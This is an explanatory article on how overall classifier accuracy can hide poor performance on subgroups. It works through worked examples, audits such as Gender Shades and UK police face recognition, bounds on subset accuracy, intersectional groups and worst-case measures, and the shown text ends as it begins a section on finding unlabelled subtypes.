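# How overall accuracy hides failures on parts of the data, and how to measure and report worst-case accuracy

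## What overall accuracy measures and what it leaves out

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as scans into "tumour" or "no tumour", or emails into "spam" or "not spam". Developers usually build one by supervised learning. They collect training data, which are cases with known correct answers (labels), and an algorithm adjusts the program until its answers closely match those labels. They then test the classifier on new cases using a test set, a separate collection of labelled cases not used in training. Overall accuracy is the share of all test cases that the classifier labels correctly.

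That share is an average, so it can be high even when results on some part of the data are very poor. In *High Test-Set Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Andrew Ng gives the example of a speech recogniser that scores well on average but badly on British speakers, because the training and test sets contained few of them. If the product then becomes popular in Britain, its accuracy drops sharply.

### An average weighted by size

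A subset, or group, is any part of the data that some rule picks out, such as the patients of one hospital or everyone over 70. A partition is a division of the data into subsets such that every case falls in exactly one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test set contains 1,000 scans from three hospitals:

| Hospital | Test cases | Labelled correctly | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 800 | 784 | 98% |
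| B | 150 | 138 | 92% |
| C | 50 | 28 | 56% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The bottom line follows from the three above it. If subset j has n_j of the n test cases and accuracy a_j, then

overall accuracy = (n₁/n) × a₁ + (n₂/n) × a₂ + … + (n_m/n) × a_m

for any partition into m subsets. The reason is simple bookkeeping: n_j × a_j is the number of correct answers in subset j, and these numbers add up to the total. Here the sum is 0.80 × 98% + 0.15 × 92% + 0.05 × 56% = 95%.

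Because Hospital C has a weight of one twentieth, overall accuracy would fall only from 95% to 92.2% if the classifier got every one of its scans wrong. Overall accuracy does limit how bad the results on a subset of a given size can be, but the limit is weak for small subsets. The weights also come from the test set and can be quite different where the classifier is used. The same classifier would be 75.2% accurate in a clinic network that draws 20% of its patients from A, 30% from B and 50% from C.

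When data are scarce, developers often replace the single test set with cross-validation. They divide the data into k equal parts, called folds, and train k times, holding out a different fold for testing each time. Each example is in exactly one fold, so the average of the k fold accuracies is also an overall accuracy, with each fold weighted equally. The spread between folds is a poor measure of how unevenly the classifier performs, because random folds mostly resemble one another. If the 1,000 scans were split into ten random folds, each would contain about five scans from Hospital C, and accuracy on each fold would probably be near 95%.

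In the simplest case of a hidden failure, the groups are the classes themselves rather than hospitals. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021), a proposal for certifying machine-learning products, gives the example of 10,000 patients of whom 100 have an illness. A model that always answers "healthy" is right about 9,900 of them, so its accuracy is 99% even though it detects none of the 100 ill patients.

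Accuracy can even rank the worse model higher here. Suppose a second model finds 90 of the 100 ill patients but raises a false alarm on 300 healthy ones. It makes 310 mistakes, so its accuracy is 96.9%, about two points below that of the model that labels everyone healthy. Winter and colleagues recommend recall in such cases. Recall is the share of ill patients that the model finds, which is its accuracy on the ill patients alone.

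### Where the errors collect

Someone who suspects a failure like Hospital C's has to know which subset to check, and some kinds of subset are harder to identify than others.

Accuracy is easy to measure for groups that are recorded in the data. Sex, hospital and class are usually columns, so an evaluator can split the test cases by column and recompute the accuracy for each group. The only obstacles are that some groups may have too few test cases and that the evaluator has to think to check.

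Other failures fall on subtypes that nobody labeled, a problem usually called hidden stratification. *Addressing Hidden Stratification* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a cat and dog classifier trained without breed labels. If it fails on one rare breed, the labels won't reveal it. More worryingly, a model that separates benign from abnormal scans might do well on average and still label a rare, dangerous disease "benign" nearly every time. Adding the missing labels can be expensive because identifying a breed takes more expertise than telling a cat from a dog. In medicine, the subtype may not even have a name yet.

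Errors also collect in class-overlap regions, where cases of different classes have similar measurements. A cat that looks like a dog falls in such a region, whatever its breed. Some of these errors are unavoidable for any classifier using those measurements. If 100 patients have identical readings and 60 of them are ill, a classifier that gives the same answer for identical readings can be right about at most 60. More training data won't change that limit, but another measurement might.

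People often confuse two unrelated meanings of "overlapping". Women and patients over 70 are overlapping groups because a woman of 75 belongs to both, but her scan may still be easy to read. Class overlap means that cases from different classes are hard to tell apart, and all the cases in an overlap region might be men from one hospital.

When groups intersect, overall accuracy is no longer the weighted average of the group accuracies, because a case in both groups counts twice. Crossing the attributes fixes this. For example, crossing sex and age puts each case in exactly one of four groups: women over 70, women 70 or under, men over 70, and men 70 or under. Crossing attributes does not address class overlap.

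### Why ordinary training neglects rare cases

Ordinary training can leave failures on small parts of the data uncorrected, just as overall accuracy can hide them, because it optimises nearly the same quantity. A loss function gives each answer a penalty, which is larger the further the answer is from the label, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the total penalty over the training data as small as possible. This is called empirical risk minimisation. Every case counts equally in the total, so a subtype with 1% of the cases has 1% of the weight.

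Suppose a change to the model would lower the loss by 1 on each case of that subtype and raise it by 0.02 on every other case. Per 100 training cases, the loss would fall by 1 on the one case of the subtype and rise by a total of 1.98 on the other 99. Training therefore tends not to make the change, even if the 0.02 increase would never have turned a right answer into a wrong one. A very flexible model may avoid this tradeoff by fitting both kinds of case, but it will still have seen only a few examples of the rare kind and will tend to do worse on new cases of that kind.

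Sohoni and colleagues illustrate this with four clusters of points at the corners of a square. The upper two belong to one class and the lower two to the other, so a horizontal line separates the classes. The clusters at the upper left and lower right are large, and the other two are small. Regularised logistic regression, a standard method, draws a diagonal line between the two large clusters and misclassifies both small ones, but its average loss is still low.

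The diagonal line makes sense given the objective, because using both cues separates the two large clusters by a wider margin. In those clusters, "left" indicates the upper class as reliably as "high" does. In the small clusters, "left" indicates the wrong class. Minimizing the average loss does little to discourage the use of a cue that works for most cases, even if it is wrong for the rest.

Real data contain such cues. In a collection of skin-lesion images that Sohoni and colleagues examined, several of the benign examples include a colourful patch. A model can correctly label those images benign by detecting the patch, which raises its test accuracy even if it has learned nothing about lesions. Such a model would probably mislabel a malignant lesion as benign if a patch appeared next to it.

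Sohoni and colleagues' experiments suggest that a model's neglect of a subclass can come from the training objective or from the difficulty of the cases, to degrees that vary between datasets. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, ordinary training reached 40.3% accuracy on the worst subclass, while training that minimised the worst subclass's loss reached 89.3%. The model was therefore able to do the task, but training for average performance put too little weight on that subclass. On the skin lesions, the same change of objective made almost no difference. The hardest images there showed lesions that doctors had needed a biopsy to diagnose, so the classes seem to overlap in appearance.

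### A documented case: Gender Shades

The best-known audit of this kind is now history, since it tested products as they stood in April and May 2017, but its design is still worth knowing. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial services, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that label a face as male or female. For a test set they collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries they chose for the high share of women in parliament and for the range of skin types. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale. Buolamwini and Gebru called types I to III "lighter" and IV to VI "darker", and crossed skin type with sex. These are the error rates they found, in per cent:

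| Group | Share of test set | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 100 | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| Women | 44.6 | 10.7 | 21.3 | 20.3 |
| Men | 55.4 | 2.6 | 0.7 | 5.6 |
| Darker | 46.4 | 12.9 | 16.5 | 22.4 |
| Lighter | 53.6 | 0.7 | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| Darker women | 21.3 | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker men | 25.0 | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter women | 23.3 | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter men | 30.3 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

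Microsoft's 93.7% overall accuracy contains a group on which it was wrong one time in five and another on which it made no mistakes. Looking at sex alone or skin type alone would have found part of the problem, with error rates of 10.7% and 12.9%. Only the crossed groups put it at 20.8%. The last four rows form a partition, and weighting them by their shares gives back the overall error for Microsoft and IBM. (For Face++ the sum comes to 9.2% against a published 10.0%, a gap the paper does not explain.)

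Worse photographs of the African members probably don't explain most of the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this using only the South African portraits, which were consistent in pose and lighting and covered the widest range of skin types. Microsoft's error rate on these portraits was 23.8% for darker women and zero for the other three groups. This check doesn't show whether the errors were caused by skin tone itself or by something that goes with it, such as hairstyle or face shape.

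The audit also shows how much overall error depends on the make-up of the test set. IJB-A, a US government benchmark from 2015, was 59.4% lighter-skinned men and only 4.4% darker-skinned women. With those proportions, the same group error rates would give Microsoft an overall error of 2.2% instead of 6.3%, and IBM 5.1% instead of 12.1%. More recently, *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) used a skin-tone classifier to estimate the make-up of several widely used face datasets. It found no significant presence of the five darkest tones on a ten-tone scale in any of them, including those built for fairness testing.

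### What later audits found

By August 2018 all three companies had released new versions. On the same portraits, the gap in error rate between the best and worst of the four groups had shrunk to 1.5 percentage points for Microsoft, 3.6 for Face++ and 16.7 for IBM. Overall error had fallen too. Amazon's system, which the first audit had not covered, had an error rate of 8.7% overall and 31.4% on darker-skinned women.

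General-purpose AI models can now do the same task. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (Elobaid, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was 96.7% accurate on one set of images, with 94.2% on women and 99.2% on men. Each group had 120 images, so the model made seven mistakes on women and one on men. Google's smaller Gemma 3n did very slightly better on women. The gaps were larger when the models had to decide whether two photographs showed the same person. Gemini was right 90.0% of the time overall but 80.1% of the time for Asian women.

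Some specialised classifiers still fail badly on subsets that a breakdown by sex and skin type would miss. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) tested open classifiers on AI-generated faces and found that one of them, DeepFace, recognised 68.7% of the "happy" women as women but only 11.3% of the "unhappy" ones. Part of that drop may have occurred because the image generator made the "unhappy" women less recognisable as women. Silva and Valença (2026), in *Towards Design Justice and Gender Perspectives*, note that Google removed gender labels from its Vision AI service.

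Most recent testing concerns face recognition, which matches photographs of the same person and can fail by missing a true match or returning a false one. In 2019 the US standards agency NIST found that accuracy differed between demographic groups for most of the algorithms it tested. In *FRTE Demographics*, a running table last updated in March 2025, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that the overall false match rate is 0.00003, then reports how much that rate varies by age, sex and region of birth.

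In Britain, the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) evaluated the software that police used to search the Police National Database. When the right person was in the test database, the software ranked them first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, or 99.9%. The laboratory also ran searches for people who were not in the database, so any match was false. At a match threshold of 0.8, false matches came up in 0.04% of searches for White subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects, and the 5.5% is an average of 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women. Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed the false matches, but the software then found 98% of Asian, 91% of White and 87% of Black subjects who were in the database.

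Such gaps can be avoided. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says that officers check every candidate match by eye, and that the department has bought a replacement algorithm that can run at settings with no significant variation between groups. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that an algorithm from the French company Idemia made no errors for any group over a range of thresholds. Science and Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports no statistically significant differences for Corsight's live system at two of the three thresholds considered. This is weaker evidence, because a test with few people per group can miss a real difference. However, Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reported in September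 that disparities between groups had persisted across the industry, although the ranking of the best algorithms had changed.

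## How far accuracy on a part can fall below the overall figure

Overall accuracy depends on how many errors a classifier makes on a test set, not on which parts of the data they occur in. In the three-hospital example, overall accuracy would still have been 95% if the classifier had misclassified all 50 of Hospital C's scans and no others.

### A floor from counting errors

Counting gives a general limit. Suppose a classifier has overall accuracy A on n cases, and a subset holds a share p of them. The classifier makes (1 − A) × n errors in all. At worst every one of them lies in the subset, which has p × n cases, so the error rate there is at most (1 − A)/p, and it can't exceed 1. Hence

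accuracy on the subset ≥ max(0, 1 − (1 − A)/p)

This floor needs no assumptions about the data or the classifier. No higher floor is possible, because the overall figure doesn't rule out the arrangement of errors that reaches this one. These are the lowest accuracies it allows:

| Overall accuracy | On 5% of the data | On 10% of the data | On 25% of the data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
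| 95% | 0% | 50% | 80% |
| 99% | 80% | 90% | 96% |

Accuracy on a subset can be as low as zero if the subset's share of the data is no larger than the overall error rate. A classifier with 99% accuracy can therefore be wrong on every example in a subset that makes up 1% of the data. For instance, if 1% of patients are ill, a model that labels every patient healthy is 99% accurate overall but misclassifies every ill patient.

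The formula can be rearranged to show that a classifier needs an overall accuracy of at least 1 − p × (1 − t) to guarantee an accuracy of at least t on every subset that holds a share p of the data. Guaranteeing 90% on every subset that holds a tenth of the data, for example, requires an overall accuracy of 99%. An overall accuracy of 95% guarantees 90% only on subsets that hold at least half the data, which is little help for a rare disease subtype or a single hospital.

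*Alpha and Prejudice* (2024) gives a version of the floor above for losses that vary in size. If every group holds at least a share α of the N training examples, the average loss of the worst-off group can't exceed the average of the Nα largest losses. When errors have a loss of 1 and correct answers a loss of 0, this bound is equivalent to that floor.

In k-fold cross-validation, each fold holds 1/k of the data, so if overall accuracy is A, accuracy on the worst fold is at least max(0, 1 − k × (1 − A)). With ten folds, one fold can be as low as 50% when the average is 95%, and as low as 0% when the average is 90% and the other nine are perfect. *Full interpretable machine learning in 2D with inline coordinates* (2021) gives the 0% case as a worst-case estimate for its breast cancer data.

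A certified limit on the overall error rate can also be exceeded on part of the data. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) describes a system that suppresses alarms in intensive care while keeping the risk of an unsafe suppression within a set limit. With a limit of 5%, the system met it overall in every run. About 6% of the evaluations lacked a usable pulse waveform, and there the risk was 7.5% (16 of 213), compared with 2.9% (180 of 6,133) where all the signals were present. That subset exceeded the limit in two of the three runs. The size of the gap is uncertain because the counts are small and the same alarms recur from run to run, but the risk was higher without the waveform in every run. With a limit of 10%, the subset exceeded it in all three.

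### What a change in the mix does

In a larger invented example, a classifier labels 10,000 test cases with 96% accuracy, so it makes 400 errors. Of these, 300 fall in a tenth of the data that a simple rule picks out, such as the cases where one measurement lies in a certain range. Accuracy is then 700/1,000 = 70% in this hard tenth and 8,900/9,000 = 98.9% in the rest. If all 400 errors had fallen in the hard tenth, accuracy there would have been 60%, the lowest possible for a tenth of the data at this overall accuracy.

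Ten random folds would give no hint of this, since nearly all the fold accuracies would lie between 94.5% and 97.5%.

The 96% holds only where one case in ten is hard. If hard cases make up a share q of the deployment mix, and accuracy within each group stays the same, then

overall accuracy = q × 70% + (1 − q) × 98.9%

Overall accuracy is 90.2% when q = 30% and 84.4% when q = 50%. At q = 30%, the same classifier makes nearly two and a half times as many errors per thousand cases as it did in testing.

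*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) covers the general case with any number of groups. The change in overall error depends on how far the groups' shares move, how much their error rates differ, and whether the shares move towards the groups with more errors. With two groups, the change is the shift in share multiplied by the difference in error rates. Here the hard group's share rises by 20 percentage points and the accuracies differ by 28.9 points, so overall accuracy falls by 0.20 × 28.9 = 5.8 points. If both groups had the same error rate, a change in their shares would not affect overall accuracy.

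The assumption that accuracy within each group stays the same can fail. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) gives the example of an algorithm that predicts unplanned hospital readmissions with 85% accuracy at one hospital and 83% at another, a difference few clinicians would worry about. If the mix of patients were the same and the whole drop came from a tenth of them, accuracy in that tenth would be 20 points lower, and lower still if accuracy on everyone else had improved. The paper therefore separates changes in the mix of patients from changes in how their outcomes depend on their features. Reweighting old test results can predict the effect of a new mix, but an evaluator needs new labelled cases to detect the second kind of change.

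### Groups that intersect

All this assumes that the evaluator has found the hard tenth. Checking one attribute at a time can miss it entirely. Suppose the four combinations of sex and age are equally common, with these accuracies:

| | Over 70 | 70 or under | All ages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Men | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| Both sexes | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The classifier is wrong about one in five of the younger women and one in five of the older men. An evaluator who checks sex and age separately finds 90% accuracy for women, men, younger people and older people, and would reasonably conclude that the classifier treats everyone alike.

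The floor formula applies here too. Each cell is half of a group with 90% accuracy, so its accuracy can't be below 80%. This limit falls quickly as attributes are added. With three yes-or-no attributes and equal cells, each cell is a quarter of such a group, and its accuracy can be as low as 60%. With four attributes the limit is 20%, and with five it is zero, even though accuracy is still 90% for both values of every attribute.

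Crossing attributes in pairs can still miss low accuracy in some cells. Three two-valued attributes give eight cells. If the cells are equal-sized, with four at 80% and four at 100%, they can be arranged so that every combination of values for two attributes contains one cell at 80% and one at 100%. Every pair then also shows 90%.

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, named this problem after the drawing of electoral districts to favour one side. In their example, which concerns positive decisions rather than accuracy, a classifier accepts only black men and white women. If the four combinations of race and sex are equally common, it accepts half of each sex and half of each race, but no black women or white men.

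There are too many combinations of attributes to check them all. Crossing d yes-or-no attributes gives 2^d cells. Ten attributes give 1,024, so a test set of 10,000 has fewer than ten cases per cell on average. If we also count groups that leave some attributes open, such as all women over 70 whatever their hospital, the number rises to 3^d − 1, or 59,048 for ten attributes. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) cites both this growth and the few samples per intersection as reasons why evaluators can't simply treat each intersection as a new protected group.

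Kearns and colleagues regard the shortage of data as the lesser obstacle, but only because their measure gives small groups less weight. They multiply a group's share of the population by the gap between its rate and the overall rate, and cap the product. With a cap of 0.01, a group with 5% of the population may have a gap of up to 20 percentage points. As in the floor formula, a smaller group can have a larger gap, so passing this test is no reassurance to someone worried about a rare subtype.

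The harder obstacle for them is computation. They proved that, under standard assumptions of complexity theory, no efficient method can always find the worst group among all combinations of attributes. In practice, they audit a classifier by training a simple model to predict its decisions from the protected attributes alone. If the model succeeds, the people it singles out form a group that the classifier treats differently. This often works, but it can miss such a group.

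Such groups also occur in real data. In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers on four datasets, about crime, law students, school results and income. Some of the training methods equalised false positive rates on each protected attribute separately, but an audit often still found combinations of attributes with substantially different rates. They measured these rates on the training data, so the results show that the problem arises without anyone intending it, but not how large it would be on new cases.

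In *CIFA*, Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026) trained a standard image classifier to tell men from women on UTKFace, a collection of face photographs. The classifier was 92.3% accurate overall and 86.6% under the worst single photographic condition, strong illumination. On the worst combination of demographic and photographic attributes, accuracy was 65.9%, which is 26.4 points below the overall figure. The gap was 21 points on another collection, FairFace, and 7.5 points on CelebA. The 65.9% needs some caution because the group may well have had only 44 photographs, in which case 29 correct answers would give that figure.

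It is less clear how often checking single attributes would give no warning at all. A group can be weak because two separate disadvantages add up, and then each attribute alone shows part of the problem. Or the combination itself can matter, as in the table above, where neither attribute has any effect alone. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, tried to distinguish these cases. They had 13 open language models answer questionnaire items about 10,000 invented Indian personas with six identity attributes, and tested the 738 pairs of attribute values that at least 50 personas shared. For each pair, they added up the effects of the single attributes and checked whether the models' answers departed from the sum. On average, the answers did so for only 3.0% of the pairs.

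That study is indirect evidence because it concerns what models attribute to people, not accuracy. It suggests that few groups are completely hidden, because single attributes usually give some warning. But the exceptions can be large, and they can be missed when a group has few examples. Rahul and colleagues' main sample had too few of the relevant personas to show an interaction between caste and class. They found one in 12 of the 13 models only when they changed a persona's identity and kept everything else fixed. In the Gender Shades audit, adding the separate effects of sex and skin type gives an error rate of 7.7% for Microsoft on darker-skinned women, but the actual rate was 20.8%.

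### Why the worst of all subsets adds nothing

The unrestricted worst case is the lowest accuracy on any subset of a given size, so reporting it avoids having to name the many possible groups. For a classifier that always gives the same answer to the same case, this figure contains no information beyond overall accuracy, even though it sounds like the most cautious one available.

The reason is that "any subset" includes the set of the classifier's own errors. To find the worst tenth of the data, one takes all the errors and, if they don't fill a tenth, adds correct cases until they do. The error rate on the worst subset of share p is therefore exactly

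min(1, (1 − A)/p)

which is the floor formula again, stated as an error rate. Before, it limited how bad a group could be. Now every classifier reaches the limit, wherever its errors lie. As Kearns and colleagues point out, one could accuse any imperfect classifier of being unfair to the people it misclassifies.

*Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) proves this formula for conditional value at risk, a measure borrowed from finance that averages the loss over the worst share of cases. Every such classifier with 90% accuracy has an error rate of 100% on its worst tenth. The measure therefore never reverses the order in which overall accuracy ranks two classifiers, though it ties them when both make enough errors to fill the subset.

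A second model that is 95% accurate and spreads its errors evenly would make 50 errors in the hard tenth and 450 elsewhere. On the unrestricted worst tenth, it scores 50%, while the 96% model of the running example scores 60%. The 96% model therefore looks safer, but it is 25 points less accurate than the second model on the actual hard tenth.

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that this problem remains under a subtler definition of the worst case, in which cases gain or lose weight instead of being included or excluded. An adversary gives each case a weight of zero or more, with an average weight of 1, to make the weighted error rate as high as possible. A limit δ restricts how far the weights may stray from equality. This distance is an f-divergence, the average of f(weight) over all cases, where f is some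 convex function with f(1) = 0.

Write e for a model's ordinary error rate and W for its error rate under the worst weights. Theorem 1 of the paper has two parts:

- If W₁ is below 1, then W₁ < W₂ exactly when e₁ < e₂.
- If W₁ equals 1, then every model with an ordinary error rate of e₁ or more also has a worst-case error rate of 1.

In the proof, all errors count the same, so the adversary gains nothing by giving one error more weight than another. If the weights differ among the errors, replacing them with their average leaves the weighted error rate unchanged and, because f is convex, never increases the distance from equal weights. The same is true of the correct cases. So the adversary needs only two numbers, a weight r₁ for all errors and a weight r₀ for all correct cases, with e × r₁ + (1 − e) × r₀ = 1. The worst-case error rate is then e × r₁, and e is the only property of the model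 that affects it.

The last step is to show that a higher e gives a higher W. Suppose the adversary can raise a model's error rate from 4% to some level W below 100%. A model with a 5% error rate starts closer to W (or is already past it), so the adversary can reach W with more nearly equal weights. It can then use the rest of the allowance δ to raise the error rate further.

The calculation is short when f(x) = (x − 1)². As long as the result is below 1,

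W = e + √(δ × e × (1 − e))

With δ = 0.5, the value Hu and colleagues used in their experiments, the 96% model has a worst-case accuracy of 82.1% and the 95% model has one of 79.6%. We can calculate both figures without knowing where either model's errors fall.

Other ways of summarising bad outcomes have the same problem, which Holland (2024) calls criterion collapse in *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control*. When the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, the error rate e determines the whole distribution of losses. If an evaluator replaces the loss with any function g of it, the average is g(0) + e × (g(1) − g(0)), and minimising that means either minimising or maximising e. Holland also shows that the model with the lowest error rate is always among the best when models are judged by quantiles of the loss or by a wide range of other measures.

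The result doesn't cover models whose answers are partly random. Zhai and colleagues give the example of five models, each 90% accurate, where at least four of the five are right on every case. If the system picks one of the five at random each time, overall accuracy is still 90%, but no case has more than a 20% chance of a wrong answer. The expected error rate on the worst tenth is then 20%, compared with 100% with any one of the models alone. This spreads the risk more evenly among people before the system answers, but about a tenth of the answers still turn out wrong.

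### Subsets that a rule must pick out

Hu and colleagues attribute the problem to the adversary's freedom to weight each case separately. To fix this, they have the user sort the cases into groups and require the adversary to give every case in a group the same weight. The adversary can then make hard cases more common but can't pick out the errors among them. The calculation is the same as the one for a deployment mix, except that it uses the worst mix instead of a known one.

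For the same f as before, and a δ small enough that no weight would become negative, the worst-case error rate is now

e + √δ × (standard deviation of the group error rates, weighted by group size)

The 96% model has an error rate of 30% on the hard tenth of cases and 1.1% on the rest, which gives a standard deviation of 8.7 percentage points. With δ = 0.5, its worst-case error rate is 4% + 0.71 × 8.7% = 10.1%, which it reaches when 31% of the cases are hard. The 95% model has the same error rate in both groups, so its standard deviation is zero and its error rate is 5% for any mix of them.

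| Measure | 96% model | 95% model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall accuracy | 96.0% | 95.0% |
| Worst tenth, any subset allowed | 60.0% | 50.0% |
| Worst weights on single cases | 82.1% | 79.6% |
| Hard tenth | 70.0% | 95.0% |
| Worst weights on the two groups | 89.9% | 95.0% |

The 96% model ranks first on the top three measures and second on the other two. The ranking changes only on measures that define groups by a rule about the cases rather than by the errors.

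Hu and colleagues found the same reversal when they compared ordinary training with training against the worst mix of groups, where the groups were either classes or subtypes of a class. In ten of twelve comparisons, ordinary training had the lower error rate on the original mix but the higher error rate on the worst mix. On an income dataset, for instance, ordinary training had error rates of 15.3% on the original mix and 30.4% on the worst mix, against 18.7% and 19.1% for the group-based method. Training against the worst weighting of individual cases gave 15.4% and 30.4%, almost the same as ordinary training.

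A rule for forming subsets may use anything recorded about a case, including its true label, except whether the classifier got the case right. The rule behind recall is allowed, because "patients who are ill" is a group that exists before the classifier gives any answer. But a rule with enough conditions can still pick out exactly the errors, for example by listing patient numbers, and the result is then the same as the unrestricted worst case. Kearns and colleagues therefore restrict their audits to families of rules too simple to fit arbitrary sets of cases. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) takes the worst case over all subsets of a given size defined by chosen features. In both approaches, the result depends on which attributes the evaluator lets the rules use.

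## Choosing the subsets to test, including those nobody has labelled

An evaluator who measures worst-case accuracy only over groups defined by rules still has to choose the rules. It makes sense to start with the groups already recorded in the data, because they are the easiest to test.

### Recorded groups

Evaluators should write down the list of subsets before anyone sees results by group, along with the cutoffs for numerical features, the minimum group size and the measure to report. Otherwise, an evaluator can in good faith drop an attribute that seemed not to matter, or move an age cutoff from 70 to 75 because the results look tidier.

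For tissue images, *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises separate tests by medical characteristics, patient demographics, ethnicity and scanning equipment. These tests are possible only if whoever compiles the test set records that information. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, adds tumour grade and stage, earlier treatment and type of specimen. In other fields, an evaluator can build a similar list by asking how the person, condition, equipment, site or labelling method might differ between two cases with the same label.

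The number of combinations of attributes grows too fast to test them all. It is usually most useful to start by splitting the groups for each attribute by true class. For example, if 5% of patients are ill at each of two hospitals, a classifier can miss a tenth of them at one and half of them at the other, yet be 95% accurate at both if it raises fewer false alarms at the second. The next combinations to test are those of attributes whose effects could plausibly make each other worse, such as skin type and lighting, which both affect the contrast of a photograph.

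Attributes are also often correlated, which makes comparisons on a single attribute hard to interpret. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* studied classifiers for small regions of mammograms. Architectural distortion, a disturbance of the normal tissue pattern, raised the risk of a missed abnormality even after adjustment for breast density, race and age. Neither density nor race was significantly associated with misses, though density did affect false alarms. Adjusted figures help explain a gap, but unadjusted figures are still worth reporting because they show how often the classifier fails the people in each group, whatever the reason.

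The minimum size for a group depends on how large a drop in accuracy the evaluator needs to detect. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets the minimum at 20 cases in one of its audits of medical images. With 20 cases, each error lowers the measured accuracy by five percentage points, and a group with a true accuracy of 90% will score 80% or less about 13% of the time. With 100 cases, that happens about 0.2% of the time. A confidence interval around each group's accuracy shows whether the group was large enough.

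Groups below the minimum should stay on the list, marked as untested. A rare cancer may well be one of them, and leaving it out can only raise the worst-group accuracy. The evaluator can collect more cases, or merge the group with a similar one if there is a medical reason to.

The developer shouldn't make the list alone. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, point out that machine-learning practitioners often don't know the subject well enough to name all the important groups, even after long exploration of the data. Doctors or other users of the system can name some of the missing groups, as can the people its errors would harm. The developer also benefits from a high worst-group accuracy, which is a good reason to have someone else approve the final list.

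### Summary measures when there are many classes

The classes in every labelled test set already divide it into groups. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Classifiers Should Do Well Even on Their Worst Classes* that a single accuracy figure is not enough, even for a fixed test set, and propose a range of worst-case measures that need no new data. Some of these measures check whether a model is exceptionally bad on a superclass, which is a set of related classes such as "vehicles".

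The simplest measure of this kind is worst-class accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any class. *Investigating the Limitation of CLIP Models* (2023), a study of models that match images with text, also uses three measures that take in more of the classes. For N classes with accuracies a₁ to a_N, they are:

- Worst@k, the average of the k lowest class accuracies
- the geometric mean, (a₁ × a₂ × … × a_N)^(1/N)
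- the harmonic mean, N / (1/a₁ + 1/a₂ + … + 1/a_N)

Suppose a model has 95% accuracy on each of nine classes and 40% on the tenth. The ordinary average is 89.5%, the geometric mean 87.1% and the harmonic mean 83.5%. Worst@2 is 67.5% and worst-class accuracy is 40%. The geometric and harmonic means are sensitive to weak classes, but a reader couldn't tell from 83.5% that one class is at 40%, so these means are better for comparing models than for describing the failure.

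Worst-class accuracy can't rank models on a hard dataset if it is zero for most of them. *Robust Distillation for Worst-class Performance* (2022) reports the average of the ten worst classes for one image benchmark because accuracy on the single worst class was usually close to zero. Even that average was 0.00% for a model with ordinary training, which averaged 26% over all classes. The geometric and harmonic means of the class accuracies are also zero if accuracy on any class is zero. The number of classes below a stated accuracy would be more informative in these cases.

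All these measures group cases by their true class, so they can fail to show that a model predicts a class too often. For example, a model that labels every patient healthy is 100% accurate on healthy patients. To detect this, an evaluator also needs precision, the share of cases assigned to a class that belong to it.

### Prompt wording and input language

Some classifiers are language models that follow a written instruction, or prompt. Here the wording of the prompt and the language of the input are further dimensions to cross with the recorded groups. Take a spam filter with two candidate prompts and a test set that is 80% English and 20% Hindi (the numbers are invented):

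| Prompt | English | Hindi | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 95% | 90% | 94.0% |
| B | 98% | 80% | 94.4% |

Prompt B wins on overall accuracy and makes twice as many mistakes on Hindi messages.

Unlike an attribute such as hospital, the wording of the prompt can be varied for every case, so differences in accuracy between prompts can't come from differences between the cases. The evaluator can also use a stricter measure, the share of cases that the model gets right under all the wordings. If accuracy is 94% under each of two prompts, this share can be anywhere from 88% to 94%.

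Which wordings to include depends on who writes the prompt. If the developer fixes it, only that prompt needs testing, but the results may not hold if the prompt or the model changes. *CASPER* (2026) gives a way to choose which subsets to recheck first after a change to a system based on a language model. If users write their own prompts, the evaluator needs a list of realistic wordings, again fixed in advance. For tests of input language, messages written by native speakers are better than translations, because a translation error can look like a classifier error.

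### Three ways to find unlabelled subtypes

None of this helps with subtypes that the data do not record. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) compares three techniques for finding them, tested on three collections of X-rays and on CIFAR-100, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs.

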